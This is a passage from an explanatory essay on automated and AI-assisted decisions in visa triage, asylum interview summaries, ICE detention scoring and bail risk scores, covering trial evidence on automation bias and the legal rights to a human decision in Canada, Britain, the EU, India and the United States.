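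An applicant can still win by challenging the officer's reasons. In *Mehrara* (2024), the department had used a later version, Chinook 3+. Justice Michael Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not dealt with the applicants' detailed evidence. He did not find Chinook unlawful. Karas reads the case as a warning that using software does not excuse poor reasoning.

There is a good argument for this approach. If the officer considered the evidence and gave sound reasons, the applicant has lost little because a spreadsheet helped. The approach also applies the same test to officers whether or not they use software, as Zerilli and colleagues would want. But it protects some applicants much better than others. Suppose an officer reads only a spreadsheet line about each of two applicants and refuses both because they seem to have weak ties to their home country. One had submitted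 twenty pages about her business and children, so a court could see that the refusal ignored them and set it aside. The other had sent a short letter without a lawyer's help, so his refusal might look adequate, although the officer spent no more time on it.

An applicant who objects to the software has to show that it affected the fairness or reasonableness of the decision. Karas notes that the department often holds the information needed to prove this. An applicant may be able to show that the officer overlooked a document, but not that Chinook's layout leads officers to overlook the same kind of document in thousands of cases. Winning in court would not reveal the wider problem either, because the court normally sends the application back to another officer, who may use the same software.

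The Federal Court has demanded more openness from lawyers. In *Hussein* (2025), a refugee claimant's lawyer used a legal research tool called Visto.ai, which invented some of the cases he cited. He admitted this only after the court had asked several times. The court held that lawyers may use generative AI but must disclose it and check what it produces, and that his conduct justified an order for costs. Just as judges have reason to know where invented cases came from, applicants have reason to know whether a sorting program handled their files, because they cannot look for mistakes made at a stage they don't know about.

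### Summarising asylum interviews in Britain

Sorting affects which official receives a file and how quickly, but a summary can affect what the official knows about the case. The Home Office has two language-model tools that produce summaries. One condenses asylum interviews, and the other finds and summarises official notes on the claimant's country. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the search tool was available to all caseworkers by July 2025 and that the interview summariser followed in April 2026. Alsherif works for Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tools.

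Most of the evidence about the tools comes from pilots that the Home Office ran in 2024. Summaries cut the time caseworkers took to review transcripts by an average of 23 minutes, or 32%. The search tool saved another 37 minutes per case. With more than 100,000 asylum appeals waiting, saving an hour on each first decision could matter a great deal to claimants and officials, if the decisions are as good.

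In the Home Office's evaluation of its summarisation tool, technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office compared a sample of decisions made with and without the summaries, and its quality checkers approved a similar share of each. It concluded that the tool neither helped nor harmed the quality of decisions. But the comparison included only summaries that had passed the specialists' check, so it cannot show what happens when a caseworker receives a faulty one. The evaluation also doesn't give the number of decisions the checkers reviewed.

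Of the 26 caseworkers who answered a survey, about six (23%) said they were not fully confident in the summaries, and only 42% thought the summaries contained the right amount of information. Some complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left these references out of the pilot to keep the tool simple. Without them, a caseworker who doubts a statement has to search the whole transcript to check it, which is presumably why some said the tool saved them little time.

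Caseworkers had more confidence in the search tool. Of the 39 who answered the survey about it, 79% thought its answers accurately represented the official notes, and 5% did not. Caseworkers reported that it provided enough information and references for 82% of their questions. But only 54% said they would keep using it, and some preferred to search the notes themselves.

These results are for a model released in 2024, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. The more lasting problem is whether anyone would notice the mistakes that remain. Suppose Nadia had told her interviewer that she was giving dates in her own country's calendar, and the summary left this out. The caseworker might then see a one-year gap between the arrest date she gave and the date on her hospital record, and refuse the claim. If she received the reasons and the transcript, she could point to what she had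 said. But she would not know whether the caseworker had misread the transcript or never seen that passage. She also could not find out whether the tool was leaving out the same detail for other people from her country.

The Home Office responds that caseworkers must still read all the evidence. The evaluation describes the summary as a way for them to refamiliarise themselves with a case, which could save time even for someone who reads everything. But Alsherif and Deen point out that nobody requires caseworkers to check the summary against the transcript. A caseworker could read both and still miss that the summary omitted one sentence from page 31. New staff may find it harder to judge what matters, and EIN reports that asylum decision-makers were leaving at an annual rate of 42.2% in 2024–25, usually after only about eleven months in the job.

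In eleven interviews, caseworkers told the Home Office that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people often cannot tell what influenced them. The pilots were also too small to show whether the tool affected all groups of claimants equally. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that a model trained largely on English and Western sources is more likely to misrepresent people whose first language is not English. Many asylum claimants are in that group, although the pilots found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality.

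In March 2026 Open Rights Group published a legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, who conclude that claimants have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI in their case and to see what it produced. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes their view that the failure to tell claimants "is likely to be unlawful". Their argument is strongest for the summaries, because claimants are well placed to spot mistakes in summaries of their own interviews. Sending them a copy would add a step and use up some of the 23 minutes, but it would let people with every reason to look for mistakes check the document.

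The barristers also warn that a caseworker who relies on a summary may overlook evidence that the law requires them to consider, or may base the decision on a mistake of fact. They say the Home Office may have a duty to find out how accurate the tools are, whether they treat groups differently, and whether it could save the same time without AI. Its evaluation partly addresses these questions, but it recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout and continuing to monitor the tools afterwards.

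A campaign group commissioned the opinion, which is not a ruling. Alsherif and Deen, writing three months later, repeat its conclusion but mention no court decision that tests it. Bringing a test case is hard, partly because, as the barristers say, a claimant who does not know about the summary has no reason to ask for it.

The Home Office describes the tools as aids that "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". It says it has assessed their effect on equality, but it declined to give the assessment to Foxglove, as Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reported. It has also refused to publish the summariser's instructions, which could show, for example, whether the tool must list inconsistencies in a claimant's story. A summary that listed them without the claimant's explanations could encourage a refusal. According to Alsherif and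 Deen, the Home Office also confirmed that it had not followed the government's own AI guidelines, and referred to the pilots when explaining why. The guidelines appeared in February 2025, after the pilots but before either tool's full rollout.

### Scoring people for detention in the United States

When Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone it wants to deport, it can often choose whether to detain or release them until their hearing. Since 2013 its officers have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help them decide. The program makes a recommendation based on whether the person is dangerous or likely to disappear. *Disappearance of discretionary detention*, an academic study of ICE records, says that the program was supposed to strongly discourage officers from detaining low-risk immigrants.

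In 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid group, sued on behalf of people detained by ICE's New York office. Their complaint, published by NYCLU (2020), alleges that by mid-2017 ICE had altered the program that scores detainees' risk so that it could no longer recommend release, only detention without bond or referral to a supervisor. It also alleges that supervisors in New York would "almost inevitably" order detention. According to ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the plaintiffs also allege that ICE changed the scoring so that people who had lived in the country for a long time counted as high risks.

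The plaintiffs obtained ICE's figures only after a freedom of information request and a separate lawsuit to enforce it. From 2013 to June 2017, ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people it classed as low risk. From June 2017 to September 2019, it released 3%. Even in the earlier period, the office detained more than half of the people it classed as low risk, so the tool was never very effective at preventing needless detention.

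A score's accuracy can matter little once someone decides what the score leads to. Release was reportedly removed from the possible recommendations, so the program could correctly predict that a man would attend every hearing and still not recommend releasing him.

ICE replied that no such policy existed and that its officers used their discretion in each case. In March 2020 Judge Alvin Hellerstein ordered the New York office to return to its practice from before June 2017. His written opinion in May found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. He based this mainly on the sharp rise in detention in the office's records. ICE accepted that a blanket policy of refusing release would have been inconsistent with immigration law, at least without a formal rulemaking process. He therefore did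 not have to decide how the program calculated its scores. The claim about how ICE altered the program comes from the plaintiffs.

The order applied to anyone the office arrested who had not already had a bond hearing before an immigration judge. It barred the office from using rules on release that were "more stringent or more onerous" than the earlier ones. ICE asked the judge to clarify or change the order, and he refused. He told the office to reconsider, by 5 June 2020, the detention of everyone the order covered. ICE appealed, then withdrew the appeal in October. In December the plaintiffs returned to court, saying an ICE official had revealed that the agency was still using the altered program.

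The two sides settled in March 2022. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE*, officers must assess each person individually, record the assessment and tell people their rights. When they set a bond, they must consider what the person can afford. ICE must also send regular reports to the plaintiffs' lawyers. These reports let outsiders check the whole system, which few people affected by the British or Canadian tools can do.

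The reports showed little change. Newsday describes a later ruling that the office was not complying with the settlement. Between March 2022 and February 2025 it had released 0.8% of people and set a bond for another 0.4%, and the judge found that "no meaningful changes were implemented". Most of that period fell under President Biden, whose government had agreed to the settlement, so a change of president had not been enough to restore the earlier practice. *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2025) describes a March 2025 filing in which the plaintiffs said that the office had released one person and offered nobody a bond between January 2024 and February 2025. They put the detention rate at 99.8%, which implies about 500 cases. The Clearinghouse still listed the lawsuit as ongoing in July 2026.

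The plaintiffs could make their argument without showing that ICE had misjudged any particular person. If a detainee had been told that an officer had weighed the facts and chosen detention, he could not easily have disproved it from his own case alone. The evidence that nobody was really choosing came from thousands of cases, and lawyers took years to obtain it.

A detained person can ask an immigration judge for bond, but he stays in jail while he waits and may not learn why the agency classified him as it did. In one New York case, ICE moved a man from a Brooklyn jail to a county jail north of the city. Government lawyers said that an assault charge had given him a "risk classification" that "mandated" the move. The judge's 2025 ruling, published by Legal Services NYC (2025), notes that they gave no details about the classification or the charge. The classification concerned where ICE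 held him, not whether ICE could detain him. But the government used it to explain a custody decision to a federal judge, who could not tell from the explanation whether it was correct.

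## Human review: how well it works and what the law demands

Authorities usually answer worries about automation with a compromise in which the system makes a recommendation and a person decides. The Home Office relies on this compromise when it tells caseworkers to read all the evidence, and ICE relied on it when it said that its New York officers used their discretion in every case. If it works, the authority gets the system's speed and consistency, and the person affected still gets reasons and someone to hold to account, which an official who signs whatever the system recommends does not provide.

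### What a reviewer needs

The judge who jailed Daniel could have discovered that his file contained another man's missed hearings, but she would have needed time to ask him about them and a way to know what his score was based on. Officials often have very little time. Visa staff in Istanbul, for example, spent just over three minutes on each application. A PSA report lists the nine facts it uses and the events in the defendant's record that produced them, according to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). With that list, she could have asked Daniel about five particular dates. A COMPAS report would not have told her how much those hearings had added to his score.

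A reviewer also needs the authority to disagree without a penalty. Officials using the Home Office's old streaming tool could approve an application it had rated red, but only by taking on extra work.

Even a judge with time, information and authority may not want to disagree with a program's advice. If she releases a defendant against that advice and he commits a crime, the newspapers will blame her, but if she follows it, she can blame the program. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. The results fit the idea that recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes.

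This could help defendants whom a nervous judge would otherwise jail. But it means advice can work partly by shifting blame away from the judge, who is supposed to answer for the decision. A harsh recommendation would presumably have the opposite effect, because a judge who ignored it would take more of the blame for a later crime.

### Agreeing with advice and following it

The best evidence on how judges use advice comes from the Dane County trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) calls it the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice. The trial covered 1,891 cases, and researchers randomly selected 948 in which to show the judge the PSA's recommendation.

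Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time. That sounds like a lot of influence, but the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published suggest otherwise:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
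| Cash bail where the PSA recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in about 70% of cases even when the judge had not seen it. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. It made the judge more likely to require cash bail from people the PSA flagged and less likely to require it from others, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed.

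The judge's error rate did not change either. The simplest explanation is that the advice changed few decisions, and some of those changes were for the worse. The trial may also have been too small to detect an improvement of one or two percentage points.

Imai and colleagues describe a second trial, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Utah judges make the first bail decision from a computer screen, without a hearing or any statement from the defendant or a lawyer. They see the charges, the arresting officer's account in a paragraph or two, and any criminal record they decide to look up.

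These judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. When it recommended release without cash bail, judges still required cash about 80% of the time if they had not seen the recommendation and about 72% of the time if they had. Overall agreement rose from about 42% to 48%, nearly the same gain as in Dane County. But the advice did change the overall result in Utah, where the share of people released without cash bail rose from about 18% to 24%.

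The Utah judges never met the defendants, so they cannot have been reacting to anyone's manner. They may have learned something from the officer's account, or they may have tolerated less risk than the officials who wrote the PSA's recommendations. Among people the PSA would have released, 14.0% of those who had to post cash were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8% of those the judge released, so the judges may have spotted real differences in risk. But nobody knows how the people who had to post cash would have behaved without that condition, and six in seven were not arrested again.

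A judge might also disagree with a risk score because, as Imai and colleagues point out, it estimates what a defendant will do if the court does not intervene. It does not estimate whether intervening would help. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of a new arrest if released without conditions. Cash bail would lower the first man's risk to 10%, but it would make the second man lose his job and raise his risk to 35%. A judge could be right to treat them differently even though their scores are the same.

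### Who overrides well

Some judges get good results when they depart from a program's advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in an American city where judges could override an algorithm. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

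To find out what the better judges did differently, the researchers collected extra facts from case reports, such as whether the defendant was homeless and what a pretrial officer had recommended. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, the better judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of misconduct. The study included only 62 judges, so these differences are suggestive at best.

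Letting only the best judges override the automated system seems less practical than teaching the other judges which facts are worth noticing, though nobody has shown that such teaching works. To restrict overrides, a court would have to identify the best judges, and if it assigned cases at random, only about one in ten defendants would come before one of them.

The average result of overrides may be a poor measure of how valuable the power to override is. If a program has used the wrong man's record, it will not correct the mistake, and Daniel needs someone who can. A court could limit the damage from careless overrides by asking judges to record their reasons, then checking which kinds of reason lead to better results.

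Virginia judges who received a risk score at sentencing often departed from it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac found that the defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient departures, while race predicted harsher ones, with longer sentences for black defendants. Some of the leniency may have been justified, since youth raises a risk score but can also make a person less blameworthy. The racial difference is much harder to defend, and it suggests that human review can bring back a bias that the designers left out of the score.

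Experiments with members of the public have also found that algorithmic advice has limited effects. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people changed their predictions about defendants in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the algorithm alone. A review of 22 observational studies of risk assessment found modest falls in imprisonment and reoffending, but the review rated the evidence as weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

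### Whether judges will become rubber stamps

These findings seem to conflict with the common fear that people will accept whatever the machine tells them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is well documented in other kinds of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in aviation and medical diagnosis. It also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct a mistake that seemed to come from an AI system if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

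Michigan used a program called MiDAS from 2013 to 2015 to find fraudulent unemployment claims. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* reports that about 85% of the 40,195 claims the program flagged were not fraudulent. When staff worked with the program, about 44% of accusations were still false. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, but if the comparison is fair, human review roughly halved the rate of false accusations.

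Judges have so far shown little sign of automation bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence that they rely too much on risk scores, and in Virginia the influence of risk scores faded over time. They think these findings should ease lawyers' fears, but they also call for longer studies.

The evidence on risk scores is reassuring, but it is almost entirely American and concerns tools that supply one number. A judge loses no time by ignoring a number, because she still has to decide the rest of the case herself, whereas if she rejects a language model's draft ruling, she has to write another one. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants corrected fewer mistakes when correcting them took more effort. If judges behave the same way, draft rulings should produce more automation bias than scores do.

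Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings that contained invented quotations and allegations nobody had made, according to the R Street Institute's *Due Processing*. The litigants were able to find the mistakes because they had written reasons to read and knew their own cases. A defendant without a lawyer might not have noticed.

Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, warned in a November 2026 speech that automation bias becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more reliable, according to the Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия*. He said that people accept answers from a machine that is usually right, so the human who checks them may gradually become a rubber stamp.

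If a program's drafts are wrong half the time, a judge learns to read them carefully. If one in 200 is wrong, she may read 199 good drafts before she reaches the bad one, and by then careful reading will seem pointless. A more reliable program still makes fewer mistakes, so the public may be better off with it. But as the program improves, the judge's signature becomes weaker evidence that she checked the draft, and a person whose draft is wrong gets less protection from her review.

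Volume makes this worse. Vos (2026), then head of civil justice in England and Wales, predicts in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* that a judge with 1,000 machine recommendations to review will end up approving them because of economic and time pressure. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Cutting the time to three minutes each would save 200 hours, and no one reading the orders could tell the difference. A court could find out how carefully its judges read by adding a few drafts with known mistakes and counting how many the judges catch.

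Sales also worries that people will lose the skill they need to check a machine's work. Young lawyers learn judgment by reading cases and writing notes that a more experienced lawyer critiques. Hilborne's *Sales* (2026), a report of the speech, quotes him as fearing that judges' "critical faculties will atrophy" if machines do their research, analysis and writing. Sales thinks it is unsustainable to insist that humans check AI judgments while removing the training they need to do so. He suggests that some lawyers and judges may need to train without AI, and that the profession may become smaller, with more intensive training.

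Sir Colin Birss, a senior English judge, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. Legal Cheek quotes him as saying that he "knew the answer and could recognise an answer as being acceptable". His check relied on knowledge he had gained without ChatGPT. A judge who has never worked out such an answer herself can tell whether a draft reads well, but will find it harder to tell whether it is right. One commenter on Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026) called Sales's view outdated, arguing that assessing an AI's output takes the same judgment as assessing any other research tool's. But Sales is asking how lawyers will acquire that judgment.

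Even a draft with no mistakes can influence a judge. Rozenberg's *Intelligence v Independence* quotes a lecture by Dame Victoria Sharp, another senior English judge, who warned that AI may offer an attractive formulation "which subtly narrows the judge's own analysis". She expects a gradual drift from standard summaries and risk scores to standard outcomes, according to The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*. Checking each draft for errors would not stop that drift.

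Singapore's chief justice, Sundaresh Menon, would therefore restrict AI according to the task. He finds the case for AI strongest when it gathers information, weaker when it analyses the material or proposes a result, and weakest when it writes the judge's reasons (Supreme Court of Singapore, *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment*, 2026). This fits the evidence on effort, because a judge who writes her own reasons has to work through the case. But he treats gathering information as the safest use, even though in asylum cases a summary that omits one sentence can decide the claim.

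### The warning labels in *Loomis*

Courts and legislators have tried to turn the requirement for human judgment into rules. In the 2016 Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing, for example when deciding whether someone could safely serve a sentence in the community, but not to use them to decide whether to send an offender to prison or for how long. The score could not be the deciding factor, and the judge had to give reasons that supported the sentence independently of the score.

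The court also required a written warning to judges with each score. The warning must state that the company keeps its method secret, that the tool identifies groups of high-risk people rather than particular individuals, and that some studies had questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. It must also state that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that the company did not design it for sentencing.

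A weakness of these rules is that a judge can nearly always find other reasons for a sentence, because the law allows a wide range and most offenders' records support several points within it. The judge who sentenced Loomis said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may well have been right, but neither he nor the higher court could check. The Dane County researchers could measure the PSA's influence only because they hid the PSA from the judge in half the cases.

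Warnings don't cancel a score's influence either. The German legal professionals who rolled a 9 on loaded dice proposed longer sentences for shoplifting, even though they knew the dice were irrelevant. A judge who is warned that a score may be unreliable knows to discount it, but not by how much.

### European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Criminal courts and police follow a separate EU directive with a similar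 rule.

European regulators have said that an authority cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a token signature to each one, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

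The court was worried about a gap in protection. If the lender made the only decision, the applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had made no decision. Daniel faces the same gap between the company that built the risk tool and the judge who signed his order.

The ruling makes the score's influence the test, which is better than asking whether someone signed the decision, but influence is hard to measure. A lender or ministry that agrees with a score 95% of the time may be relying on it heavily or reaching the same answer for its own reasons. Withholding the score in a random sample of cases, as the Dane County trial did, can distinguish the two. On the trial's evidence, the Dane County judge did not draw strongly on the PSA.

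In 2025 the same court ruled on what people can learn about such decisions, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the claim against her right to an explanation.

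A Wisconsin defendant facing prison therefore has less right to know how his risk score was calculated than an Austrian customer has to an explanation of an automated decision about a phone contract. Loomis could check his answers but not the weights given to them, and no judge examined the weights on his behalf.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for the people who make and use high-risk AI systems. These include systems that help a court research facts and law or apply the law to a case, and tools that help officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications. The court category excludes purely administrative tools, such as those that only remove names from rulings. The Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems while they are in use. According to Vos, it does not ban machines from advising judges.

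The Act defines human oversight in more detail than most laws do. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and decide to disregard or reverse it. The body using the system must ensure they have the necessary training, competence and authority. These requirements cover most of what the judge in Daniel's case lacked, though the Act does not specify how much time she should have, and no law could make her willing to disagree. The Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, so someone like Nadia would learn that a program had summarised her interview.

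The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the duties on these systems, but EU lawmakers have backed a delay until December 2027.

### Britain and India

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has loosened Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone if they tell the person and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a token signature is not enough to make a decision human, but what counts as meaningful is open to dispute.

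A stricter rule still applies to decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion, health or ethnic origin. Asylum claims almost always involve such data, since the Refugee Convention protects people persecuted for reasons such as their politics or religion. Software could not normally refuse Nadia's claim on its own unless she explicitly agreed, or a law allowed it and a substantial public interest required it. A defendant's missed hearings do not count as sensitive data, although separate rules govern police and prosecutors.

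The English judiciary has set itself a firmer limit. In October 2026 Birss issued a position statement, quoted by Legal Cheek, that forbids judges to let AI decide cases or replace their own reasoning and discretion. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that judges must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and remain fully accountable for it. They may use only approved tools, with web access switched off. New tools can be approved only through a steering group led by Birss, which should stop judges from adopting tools privately.

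Before it published the statement, the judiciary ran pilots on tasks such as summarising, building chronologies and analysing documents, to test how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed. Publishing the results would help outsiders judge whether the rule is realistic. If checking a summary properly takes as long as reading the documents, judges will be under pressure to abandon the tool or skip the checks.

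The statement is also guidance for judges and does not give litigants a new right. A defendant who suspects that a judge approved an AI summary without reading it would still have to rely on an ordinary appeal and would have trouble proving the suspicion.

Similar guidelines from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which Britain still belongs, state that people must always have effective access to a human judge, that AI outputs are never binding, and that courts must be open about using AI to draft decisions.

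Indian courts are setting similar limits. In 2026 the High Court of the state of Gujarat published a policy that bans AI for drafting orders and for sentencing but allows it for administration, research and drafting support, according to Deccan Herald's *Justice in the time of algorithms*. The distinction between drafting and drafting support will be hard to enforce. The article notes that even asking a language model to improve a judgment's wording can change its meaning. A judge who wrote that a witness was "not wholly reliable" might accept "unreliable" as tidier, and the defendant could lose an appeal as a result.

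Vos calls the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions the most difficult problem in this area. Software that can do legal research can also answer the question the judge has to decide, much faster than anyone can check the answer. A rule that depends on this line therefore needs evidence of how judges use the software, such as logs of what they asked it and how long they spent on each reply.

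### Three rights to a human decision

These laws vary in what they protect. *The right to human decision*, a paper on such proposals, distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a person decide instead, and a right to exclude machines altogether from certain decisions. According to the paper, governments with authority over most of the world's population, including China, the United States and the EU, have endorsed some version of a right to human decision.

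The right to contest mainly protects people against mistakes in their own cases. It burdens the authority least, because the authority can keep automating everyone else's decisions. But it only helps people who know a machine was involved and have been given reasons they can dispute, and it applies only after the decision. Seven weeks in jail would be over before many appeals finished. In asylum cases, the right offers little protection unless the state has to wait for the result before sending the person home.

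It also favours people with the money or education to appeal, as Huq warned. An authority could avoid this by automatically sending every adverse decision to a reviewer. Reviewers would then have far more cases and would probably spend less time on each. Huq's other worry, that reviewers introduce new mistakes, would apply to every case.

A right to opt out protects a person's choice about how the state treats them. Someone who wants a judge to hear them can insist on it before anything goes wrong, without having to show that the machine made a mistake. But if the machine decides in a week and a judge takes a year, only people who can wait will have a real choice. Officials might also suspect that anyone who avoids the machine has something to hide. And claimants cannot opt out of a tool they don't know about, as with the Home Office's summaries.

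A right to exclude machines protects the public's interest in courts whose judges answer for their rulings, an interest that no single defendant can give away for a quicker result. Because people can't waive the right, it also protects them from pressure to accept an automated decision. The drawback is that it bars machines even where they would jail fewer harmless people than judges do.

The English position statement comes closest to exclusion, the British Act is mostly about contesting decisions, and Article 22 contains elements of all three rights. Whichever right a law grants, it has to define what counts as a human decision. If a person only has to sign a draft, the right to a human reviewer could mean only that a second person signs the same draft.

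### Small claims decided by consent

Opposition to machine decisions is much weaker when the parties choose them. Vos thinks nobody should impose a machine's judgment on people who have not agreed to it, but he sees no objection in principle when competent commercial parties agree. He points out that people already accept such decisions in large numbers. eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, about 90% of them without human involvement.

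In December 2025 the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for small construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. The software evaluates the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews. Vos expects people to choose machines first for questions that are largely calculation, such as damages for an injury or the value of a minority shareholding. He believes English courts could not offer the same service without legislation, because the right to a human judge is so well established. He also thinks a machine can probably never be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees, though he accepts that others disagree.

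Sales is more open to experiments. According to Hilborne, he thinks people can already waive some of their Article 6 rights if they do so freely and are properly informed. Sales suggests that parties could agree to let AI decide certain kinds of dispute, and that low-value civil claims are an obvious place to start. AI might also make the first decision in fields such as planning or welfare, subject to review by a human court. He regards serious criminal proceedings as "a very different matter".

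In India, Supreme Court judge Joymalya Bagchi has proposed AI-powered courts that would grant divorces by mutual consent around the clock, according to The New Indian Express' *Round-the-clock justice*. These cases involve no dispute, so the program would mostly check that the couple meet the legal conditions. The main risk is that one of them has agreed under pressure, which a judge who spoke to each of them alone might notice but a program reading their forms would not.

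There are good reasons to treat small civil claims differently. If a machine wrongly rejects a £400 claim for a faulty sofa, the buyer loses £400, which the seller could pay back if a court later found the mistake. The alternative is often no decision at all, because a lawyer would cost more than the claim is worth. The dispute is also between two private parties, neither of whom has the state's power to imprison the other.

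Consent to machine decisions needs some protection. A shop could put it in terms that customers accept without reading, and a company that appears before the same program thousands of times will learn which arguments work. Sometimes only one side will agree, since a debtor who benefits from delay has no reason to choose a faster court. A sensible rule would require both parties to agree after the dispute has arisen, with a human judge available at a similar cost.

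That rule would rarely work in a bail court or an asylum office. A man in a cell who can have the program's decision today or a judge's next month may agree to the program only to get out. A claimant in immigration detention is in much the same position, and also worries that refusing might annoy the ministry that will decide her claim. Their consent would be meaningful only if the state offered a human decision just as quickly, but a shortage of judges and officials is a large part of why the state wants to automate these decisions.
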